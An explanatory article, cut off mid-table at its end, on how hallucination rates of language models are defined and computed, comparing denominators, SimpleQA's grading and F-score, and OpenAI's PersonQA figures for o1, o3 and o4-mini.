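# How language model hallucination rates are measured, and why they are hard to compare

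## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate measures how often a language model states something false as if it were true. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong.

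These errors are troublesome because they are plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer has the same form as a correct one, so a reader who sees only one has no cue to check it.

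The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without any external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Kalai and colleagues note that the language model error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

### Errors about the world and errors about a document

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier survey in separating factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions that the user supplied. For example, a wrong birthday is a factuality error, and a summary that reverses a report's findings is a faithfulness error.

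The same answer can be marked right or wrong depending on whether it is checked against a source text or against the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes's home at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes "is a fictional character and has no real address", which is true but contradicts the passage.

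*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for also comparing a model's output with its training data. On this view, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. This position is coherent but hard to test, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

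The subject here is mainly errors about the world. Most of the disputed figures come from tests of whether a model answers factual questions correctly.

### How a test sorts the answers

Many of these tests are closed-book, meaning that the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine or supplied documents. Each question has a reference answer, which the test's makers take to be correct. A grader, usually another language model but sometimes a person, compares the model's response with the reference answer and assigns a mark.

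Several of the best-known disputes concern reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to write a chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought can help a model work something out or detect a reason for doubt, but in a closed-book test it doesn't let the model look anything up.

A model can also abstain from answering, for instance by replying "I don't know". Abstentions cause most of the problems with hallucination rates, because they are neither correct answers nor false statements, and anyone calculating a rate must decide how to treat them.

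*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into four outcomes and illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Outcome | Symbol | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | C | "24.8" |
| Partly correct: accurate, but not at the level of detail asked for | P | "25" |
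| Wrong | W | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Abstained | A | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

Many tests drop the partly correct grade and use only correct, incorrect and "I don't know". A slip of one digit and a wholly invented answer then both count as one wrong answer, and a response such as "I would guess 24.8" doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this division is a "false trichotomy", but say it at least allows for abstention. An answer marked wrong is also not always a hallucination. Terven and colleagues grade by exact matching against a list of accepted answers, and they point out that a valid answer missing from the list will be marked wrong.

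### The formulas

Let C, P, W and A be the number of responses with each outcome, and let N = C + P + W + A be the total number of questions. Nearly every figure in this field is a ratio of these counts.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N |
| Attempt rate | (C + P + W) / N |
| Error rate over all questions | W / N |
| Error rate over attempted answers | W / (C + P + W) |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | W / (P + W + A) |
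| Penalised score | (C − L × W) / N |

Each of the three error rates has been called a "hallucination rate." All three count wrong answers, but OpenAI divides by all questions, Bang and colleagues by attempted questions, and Jackson and colleagues by non-correct responses.

Each rate is useful for a different purpose. The error rate over all questions gives the chance that a user who asks one of the test's questions will receive a false answer. Someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it needs the error rate over attempted answers. The rate over non-correct responses measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one. The error rate over all questions equals the attempt rate times the error rate over attempted answers, so a model can lower its error rate over all questions by attempting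 fewer of them, even if the answers it still gives are no more reliable.

The penalised score combines right and wrong answers in one number. A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts L points and an abstention adds nothing. The score is accuracy when L = 0 and the net score, the share correct minus the share wrong, when L = 1.

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50 per cent at L = 1, 75 per cent at L = 3 and 90 per cent at L = 9. At L = 0, guessing is better than abstaining if the model has any chance of being right, which is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes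 hallucinations*, blame accuracy-based leaderboards for encouraging models to guess. They propose telling the model the scoring rule along with the question, and they call such a question an open rubric.

### Two models, several rates

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each answer is graded either right or wrong. Model A answers every question and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 40.

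| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Attempt rate | 100% | 60% |
| Error rate over all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 50% | 33% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 100% | 33% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 0 | 20 |

The same responses give model A a hallucination rate of 50 or 100 per cent and model B a rate of 20 or 33 per cent, depending on the denominator. (B scores 33 per cent over both attempted questions and non-correct responses only because it happened to attempt 60 questions and 60 of its responses were not correct.) A's 100 per cent carries little information. A model that answers every question will score 100 per cent over non-correct responses even if it gets 99 out of 100 right, because it can fail only by giving a wrong answer.

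B does better on all three error rates, but A is more accurate. A has 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones, so A gets the higher penalised score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of the credit for a right one. Setting that penalty requires a judgement about how the answers will be used, which testing cannot provide.

Real models show the same trade-off. In a 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

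In that comparison the two net scores were close. Other pairs of models lie much further apart, and then the choice of denominator can reverse their order. Bang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, and they published the refusal rate, the share correct and the error rate over attempted answers. From these one can recover the other figures. Two of their models, both from 2024 and long superseded, make the point:

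| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.7% | 52.6% |
| Attempt rate | 16.9% | 95.9% |
| Error rate over attempted answers (as published) | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Error rate over all questions (recomputed) | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses (recomputed) | 9.0% | 91.3% |
| Net score (recomputed) | 0.6 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o's published hallucination rate is slightly lower than that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. But GPT-4o's rate is about five times Llama's when calculated over all questions, and about ten times Llama's when calculated over non-correct responses. Llama's two low rates come almost entirely from refusing five questions in six. When it answers, it is wrong about half the time. Few people would want to use it as a reference work, yet these two rates make it look much safer than GPT-4o. Heavy abstention is not limited to small or old models.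 On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

### What published papers mean by the term

Researchers have not settled on one of these formulas, or even on one definition of the error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases by Maleki and colleagues, which found no consistent usage of the word. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The rest did not make this distinction, so a hedged answer or even an "I don't know" could be counted together with a flat falsehood. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of the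 24, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* asks what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" actually measures. The question matters when reading *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), which tested a prompting method on eleven models. The method has the model list the information a question requires, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average is high enough. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Şenol calculated the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. The average rate fell from 13.1 per cent with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9 per cent with the new method, a reduction of 32 per cent.

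Şenol also gives the figures needed to calculate the alternatives. Among attempted answers, the error rate fell from 13.1 to 10.3 per cent, a reduction of 21 per cent. Among responses that were not correct, it fell from 100 to roughly 42 per cent, a reduction of 58 per cent. The starting figure was 100 per cent because the ordinary prompt allowed no abstentions. Any of the three reductions could be used to advertise the method, but none shows that the share of all questions answered correctly dropped from 86.9 to about 79 per cent.

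Other papers change the numerator as well. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, counts a hallucination whenever a model answers when it should have abstained. One experiment gave models 100 TruthfulQA questions with no accompanying evidence. Its rule was that a model without evidence should abstain, so any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo all scored 100 per cent when given no instruction to abstain. Şenol's eleven models averaged 12.8 per cent when asked TruthfulQA questions directly. The two studies used different models and question formats, but Hintsanen's definition alone is enough to produce the higher figure, because any model that answers every question scores 100 per cent. Hintsanen describes the experiment as a measure of abstention, not factual accuracy, although the column in the results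 table is headed "Halluc".

Kim and colleagues' own proposal would change the count again. They put each question to the model in 30 paraphrases, also varying the instructions and sampling settings, and recommend about ten paraphrases for routine use because the labels change little after that. If the original answer is not correct but some paraphrase gets the right one, they label the question a "semantic illusion". If every response is wrong and none expresses doubt, they label it a "confabulation". Both count as hallucinations, but a question does not count if the model never gets it right and admits uncertainty at least once. This helps with diagnosis because it separates facts that a model cannot produce from facts that it produces unreliably. Read literally, however, their formal definition has odd results in some cases. An "I don't know" in reply to the original question becomes a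 hallucination if any paraphrase gets the right answer. A confident falsehood also stops being a hallucination if a single paraphrase gets an "I don't know".

The choice of formula does not always matter. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote given academic papers and computed three hallucination rates from the same answers, each weighing invented and omitted names differently. One of the rates is zero when a list omits no real names, even if it contains invented ones, yet the three correlated above 0.98 and ranked the academic fields identically. Such agreement usually breaks down when models abstain at different rates. Two models with the same attempt rate keep their order whether the hallucination rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones, but the order can flip when one model attempts a sixth of the questions and the other attempts nearly all of them.

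## SimpleQA and its three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short factual questions, on 30 October 2024. Many later hallucination rates come from this test, a revised version of it, or tests that copy its grading. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how they built SimpleQA. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV).

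Wei and colleagues used only short questions because a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and someone would have to check each one. Older tests such as TriviaQA (2017) also used short questions, but had become too easy for the best models.

### How OpenAI chose the questions

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions with reference answers. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. Writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. Wei and colleagues estimated from a later check of 1,000 questions that about 3 per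 cent of the set was faulty.

Dates make up 32.8 per cent of the answers, people 24.1 per cent and numbers 15.3 per cent. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

The rule that most affects the results is that every question had to be hard. While writing a question, the trainer graded answers from four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4 with different release dates, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. Abstentions did not count as incorrect, so the rule also excluded questions that all four models declined to answer. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let slightly easier questions through.

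This selection makes error rates on SimpleQA much higher than they would be on unselected questions. Suppose trainers draft 1,000 questions. The models always get 800 of them right, and on the other 200 each answer has an even chance of being wrong. The error rate over all the drafts is 10 per cent. The filter removes the 800 easy questions and about 12 of the hard ones, on which all four answers happened to be right. On the remaining 188 or so, the same models have an error rate of 50 per cent. The real size of the effect is unknown, because Wei and colleagues do not report how many drafts the trainers discarded. But an error rate of 40 per cent on SimpleQA does not mean that 40 per cent of a chatbot's everyday answers are false. Many everyday requests, such as those for advice or computer code, have no single short answer.

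The filter used only OpenAI's models, so it could have selected questions that were harder for those models than for other companies' models. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing four Claude models from Anthropic. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. This is some evidence against such a bias, but it isn't decisive, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35 per cent of the questions unanswered and was right more often than GPT-4o on those it attempted.

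### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A ChatGPT model grades the responses using a long prompt with worked examples. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
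| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the whole reference answer, but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

With only two grades, "I don't know" would count the same as a wrong answer such as "Virgil van Dijk". Wei and colleagues wanted to find out whether models "know what they know". Their ideal model gets as many questions right as it can and does not attempt those it isn't confident about. A separate grade for unanswered questions makes it possible to tell such a model from one that guesses.

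Expressing doubt doesn't affect a response's grade unless the response withholds the answer. In the grading prompt's examples about the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives both names and adds "but I'm not sure" is correct. A response that suggests a child may be named James and advises the user to check is incorrect. A hedged error therefore counts the same as a confident one, although nearly all the researchers Kim and colleagues surveyed wanted to distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty.

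The "not attempted" grade also covers more than abstentions. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, so they are graded as either incorrect or not attempted. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" is graded incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is graded not attempted. If the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is graded incorrect and "around 100k" is graded not attempted. A model can therefore avoid some incorrect grades by being vague.

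*Cortex* (2026), which used SimpleQA in research on storing information in a model's parameters, moved this boundary with a shorter grading prompt that marks incomplete answers as incorrect. The prompt reserves "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a factual claim. Under this prompt, the half-answer about Malia could count as an error, which would raise the model's error rate even though its answer was the same.

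### Putting the grades into one number

Wei and colleagues summarise the grades in two measures. "Overall correct" is what the previous section called accuracy. "Correct given attempted" is the share of attempted answers that are right, or 100 per cent minus the error rate over attempted answers. They then combine the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers.

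The SimpleQA paper reports results for eight models, all long superseded. Five are enough to show how the measures behave. The net scores are recomputed from the published grades, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct given attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
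| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

(For GPT-4o the paper prints 38.0 as the share correct given attempted. This looks like a slip, since 38.2 divided by 99.0 is 38.6 per cent.)

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same F-score, yet GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5 per cent of the questions incorrectly, compared with 19.6 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. Wei and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example. A model that answers every question and gets 30 per cent right has an F-score of 30 per cent and is wrong on 70 per cent of the questions. A model that is right on 80 per cent of its attempts but only about 19 per cent of all questions has the same F-score, but is wrong on about 5 per cent of the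 questions.

The table also includes early results for two reasoning models. o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o did, and o1-mini left 28.5 per cent unanswered, against 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that these models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. The figures fit that explanation but do not test it, because the models differ in other ways too. Any such recognition was also limited, since o1-mini was still wrong on 89 per cent of the questions it attempted.

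### When a guess raises the F-score

The F-score has a flaw, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge and credit Adam Kalai with pointing out. It can reward a model for guessing. To see how far this goes, take C, W and N from the previous section (correct answers, wrong answers and questions). The share correct given attempted is C / (C + W), and its harmonic mean with accuracy is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

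F = 2 / (N/C + (C + W)/C) = 2C / (N + C + W)

The F-score is therefore twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. Now suppose the model guesses on one question that it would otherwise have skipped, with probability p of being right. The number of attempts goes up by one whether the guess is right or wrong, and the number of correct answers goes up by p on average. The expected score becomes

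2(C + p) / (N + C + W + 1)

Cross-multiplying shows that this is higher than the old score exactly when

p > C / (N + C + W) = F / 2

So a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 0.5, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right.

The two hypothetical models in the previous section have the same F-score. Model B got 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstained on 40, which gives an F-score of 80 / 160, or 0.5. If it guesses on the 40 it skipped and a quarter of the guesses are right, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong, the same as model A, and its F-score is still 0.5. If 30 per cent of the guesses are right, the F-score rises to 0.52, while the number of false answers rises from 20 to 48.

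Wei and colleagues describe a milder problem. Their appendix proves that guessing always pays when the model has a better than even chance of being right. That is true, because F cannot exceed 1 and so F / 2 cannot exceed one half. But one half is the threshold only for a perfect model, and weaker models should guess at much longer odds. GPT-4o, with its F-score of 38.4 per cent, would gain from any guess with more than a 19 per cent chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku the threshold is about 4 per cent. (The main text of the paper also confines the problem to models that perform below 50 per cent, a condition that the proof in the appendix does not need.)

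The same result shows how heavily the F-score penalises errors. A score with penalty L for each wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above a probability of L / (1 + L). Setting this equal to the F-score's threshold, F / 2, gives L = F / (2 − F). At an F-score of 0.5, the metric penalises a wrong answer a third as much as it rewards a right one. The penalty approaches 0 for weak models and reaches 1 only for a perfect one. The F-score therefore discourages guessing more than accuracy does but less than the net score does.

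Wei and colleagues propose the penalised score as a remedy, though they call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". With their example penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 per cent of its attempts are right. None of their eight models came close to that threshold, and their results table reports F-scores instead.

Applying the penalty changes the ranking considerably. GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falls behind it once the penalty exceeds about 0.38. At a penalty of 9, the best of the eight models is Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model that got 5.7 per cent of the questions right and did not attempt 75 per cent. Even at a penalty of 1, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat all eight. This is partly because of how OpenAI selected the questions, as the same models would have made fewer errors on an easier set.

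### The calibration experiments

An incentive to abstain helps little if a model can't identify its doubtful answers. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 75 per cent confidence, about 75 are right. Wei and colleagues tested the calibration of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini in two ways.

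In one experiment, Wei and colleagues asked the models for a best guess and a confidence score between 0 and 100 per cent. They sorted the answers into 15 equally wide bands of stated confidence and calculated the accuracy in each. Accuracy tended to rise with stated confidence but was consistently well below it.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked the models each question 100 times at temperature 1, a sampling setting that lets the answers vary. They compared how often the most frequent answer to each question appeared with how often it was right, this time in 30 bands with equal numbers of questions. Accuracy again rose with frequency. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer it gave 60 times out of 100 had about a 60 per cent chance of being right. In both experiments o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini.

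These results are good evidence that the models had some information about their own reliability. GPT-4o made little use of it in the main test, where it attempted 99 per cent of the questions and got most of them wrong.

The amount of overconfidence is harder to interpret because the selection of questions can exaggerate it. If GPT-4 gives 75 per cent as its confidence on each of 100 draft questions and gets 75 right, it is perfectly calibrated on the drafts. If it also gives the same answers every time, a filter that removes the questions it gets right leaves 25 on which its accuracy is zero but its stated confidence is still 75 per cent.

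Selection can lower accuracy in the repeated-question experiment in the same way. That experiment also grouped answers by matching their text, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different answers, which lowers the measured frequency. These effects change the gap between accuracy and frequency in opposite directions, and o1-preview's close match between the two may be partly because the effects cancel out.

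### How developers report the results now

Recent publications often use SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of 1,000 questions from researchers at Google, in place of the original 4,326, but they do not all report the same measure. Google DeepMind (2025) reports only accuracy, which was 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy does not show how many of the remaining 27.9 per cent of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly and how many it abstained on.

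*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the revised set, leads with the F-score instead and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6 per cent. That score alone also fits a wide range of behaviour. A model could reach it by answering 38.5 per cent of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering every question and getting 44.4 per cent wrong.

Accuracy and the F-score together determine the share of questions that received each grade, although neither alone shows how often a model abstained. Rearranging the formula gives the attempt rate as twice the accuracy divided by the F-score, minus 1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is 2 × 54.5 / 55.6 − 1, or about 96 per cent. If the two published figures describe comparable runs, the model gave wrong answers to about 41.5 per cent of the questions and abstained on only 4 per cent.

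Some reports, such as Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, give the share of each grade directly, along with both of OpenAI's measures and the F-score. The report is part of a collection of test code published by the UK government. In a run from September 2025, the small model GPT-5-nano attempted 42.2 per cent of the SimpleQA Verified questions and got 10.8 per cent of all questions right, which means it answered 31.4 per cent wrongly. Its F-score was 15.2 per cent. The testers had to choose the settings with some care to reproduce the result, because accuracy fell when they limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

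In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded answers to SimpleQA Verified as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It charted the net score, explaining that a model that guesses often will give both right and wrong answers. By September it had dropped SimpleQA from its tests of factual hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 charts the share of each grade and the net score, but for a different test, AA-Omniscience.

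*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) also use OpenAI's three grades and F-score, but with different questions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a test of safety knowledge, defines the F-score in the same way but calls it "accuracy" in the rest of the paper. Under that naming, GPT-5-nano's accuracy in the UK run would be 15.2 per cent, although the model answered only 10.8 per cent of the questions correctly.

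## PersonQA and the reported rise from o1 to o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) compared them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on PersonQA, the company's internal test of questions about people. The published figures, in per cent, were:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |

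News reports mostly covered the second row, where o3's rate is twice o1's, and gave much less attention to the first, where o3 is 12 points ahead.

### The headlines

Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credits the news site TechCrunch with the first report and puts o3's rate at "about twice" o1's. TechSpot called the result a reversal of the trend towards fewer errors with each new model. In *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), the OECD's AI incident monitor classed the result as an "AI Hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but nobody had reported any.

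At first the system card gave hallucination figures only for PersonQA. Willison (2025) quoted the passage on 21 April in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, and it contains no SimpleQA results, which OpenAI added later. Willison found the rise from 16 to 33 per cent interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines", because OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

In May the New York Times made the broader claim that the newest reasoning systems "are generating more errors, not fewer" (*AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*, 2025, reprinted in the Star). The article cites hallucination rates as high as 79 per cent, o4-mini's result on SimpleQA. It gives hallucination rates from both tests but no accuracy figures, so readers could not see from it that o3 also gave more right answers than o1. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that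 hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

The o3 system card's figures come from tests without web browsing, which the model could use in ChatGPT. OpenAI explains this in its later system card for ChatGPT agent and adds that o3 does better with browsing.

### Shares of which questions?

The system card describes both PersonQA and SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If both rows of the PersonQA table were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100 per cent, because an attempted answer is either right or wrong. They add up to 63 per cent for o1, 92 for o3 and 84 for o4-mini. OpenAI does not state the denominator, but the simplest explanation is that both rows are shares of all questions and that the models left the remaining 37, 8 and 16 per cent unanswered.

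The totals alone don't rule out that accuracy is a share of all questions while the hallucination rate is a share of attempted ones. Under that reading, o1 would have attempted 47 / (100 − 16), or 56 per cent, of the questions, and o3 88 per cent. But that reading does not fit an older result. In the December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported a hallucination rate of 60 per cent on SimpleQA for the smaller model o1-mini. The results of Wei and colleagues imply that o1-mini was wrong on about 63 per cent of all SimpleQA questions and 89 per cent of those it attempted. The reported 60 per cent is close to the first figure and far from the second.

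OpenAI's later model card for gpt-oss suggests the same. It defines the hallucination rate as "did the model answer the question incorrectly", while the April card uses the vaguer phrase "checking how often the model hallucinated".

This inference is uncertain because it assumes that OpenAI calculated the rate in the same way for both tests and gave each response a single grade. If a response could count as both accurate and hallucinated, for example by adding a false detail to a correct answer, the unanswered shares would be larger than 37, 8 and 16 per cent.

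### The same results with other denominators

On the all-questions reading, o1 got 47 of every 100 questions right and 16 wrong, and abstained on 37. It therefore attempted 63, and its error rate over attempted answers was 16 / 63, or 25 per cent. Its error rate over non-correct responses was 16 / 53, or 30 per cent. The same steps give the other two columns:

| PersonQA, per cent | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
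|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate (inferred) | 63 | 92 | 84 |
| Error rate over all questions (as published) | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 30 | 80 | 75 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 31 | 26 | −12 |

o1 has the lowest error rate whichever denominator one uses, but the size of its lead over o3 varies a great deal. o3's rate is about 1.4 times o1's over attempted answers, twice over all questions and 2.7 times over non-correct responses.

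o3 also ranks last, behind o4-mini, when the rate is calculated over non-correct responses, even though it gave more right answers than o4-mini and fewer wrong ones. This is because o4-mini abstained on a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini didn't answer 64 correctly and abstained on 16 of those, while o3 didn't answer 41 correctly and abstained on 8. Someone choosing between the two models for questions like these would have no reason to prefer o4-mini.

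Choosing between o1 and o3 is harder, because o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o1 scores 47 − 16L per 100 questions and o3 scores 59 − 33L. The scores are equal when L is 12/17, or about 0.7, with o3 ahead below that value and o1 ahead above it. OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. For example, o3 leads by 42.5 to 39 when L is 0.5, and o1 leads by 31 to 26 when L is 1.

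### More answers or worse answers?

In the system card, OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o3's tendency to "make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The company added that more research was needed to understand the cause.

The error rate over all questions is the attempt rate times the error rate over attempted answers. o3's attempt rate was 1.46 times o1's, and its error rate over attempted answers was 1.41 times o1's, so the two factors contributed about equally to the reported doubling. If o3 had still attempted 92 per cent of the questions but had o1's error rate over attempted answers, its hallucination rate would have been 23 per cent instead of 33.

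So answering more questions explains only about half of the rise. The other half could have occurred even if o3 knew as much about people as o1 did. Suppose o3 gave the same answers as o1 to the 63 questions that o1 attempted, then attempted 29 more, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. Its totals would be 59 right, 33 wrong and 8 unanswered, which match the published figures. o3 would then be just as reliable as o1 on the questions both answered, and its higher error rate would come entirely from questions that o1 skipped, which were presumably harder.

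OpenAI's o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 had got right, and made up for them on other questions. OpenAI has not published the results for each question, which would be needed to tell these cases apart.

Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, offers another explanation in the New York Times article. She says that systems trained by reinforcement learning start to focus on one task and forget others. That may happen in some models, but o3 was more accurate than o1 on both of OpenAI's tests, so there is little sign that it lost more facts than it gained.

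### The SimpleQA rows of the same table

The hallucination rate rose much less from o1 to o3 on SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI had selected to be hard for its earlier models. The unanswered shares and the last three rows are again recomputed.

| SimpleQA, per cent | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (as published) | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate (as published) | 44 | 51 | 79 |
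| Unanswered | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 48 | 51 | 80 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 83 | 100 | 99 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 3 | −2 | −59 |

OpenAI describes the effect of o3's extra claims as minor on SimpleQA. One reason is that o1 already attempted 91 per cent of the questions, so o3 could not attempt many more. But on PersonQA, o1 had left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

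A smaller share of o3's extra answers were right on SimpleQA than on PersonQA, though. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, o3 attempted about 9 more than o1, but got only 2 more right and 7 more wrong. On PersonQA, it got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o1 therefore overtakes o3 at a lower penalty for wrong answers on SimpleQA, about 0.3, although rounding affects this estimate a lot because the differences are so small.

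The 79 per cent in the New York Times article also needs to be compared with the error rates of models that do not reason before answering. Wei and colleagues found that two such models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, were wrong on about 90 and 61 per cent of SimpleQA questions. On this test, o4-mini and o3 therefore each made fewer errors than the comparable model without reasoning.

### Other PersonQA results from OpenAI

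OpenAI has published PersonQA figures for the same or similar models in several documents, and the table shows how much those figures differ. The last two columns are recomputed on the all-questions reading.

| Model | Published | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Unanswered | Error rate over attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
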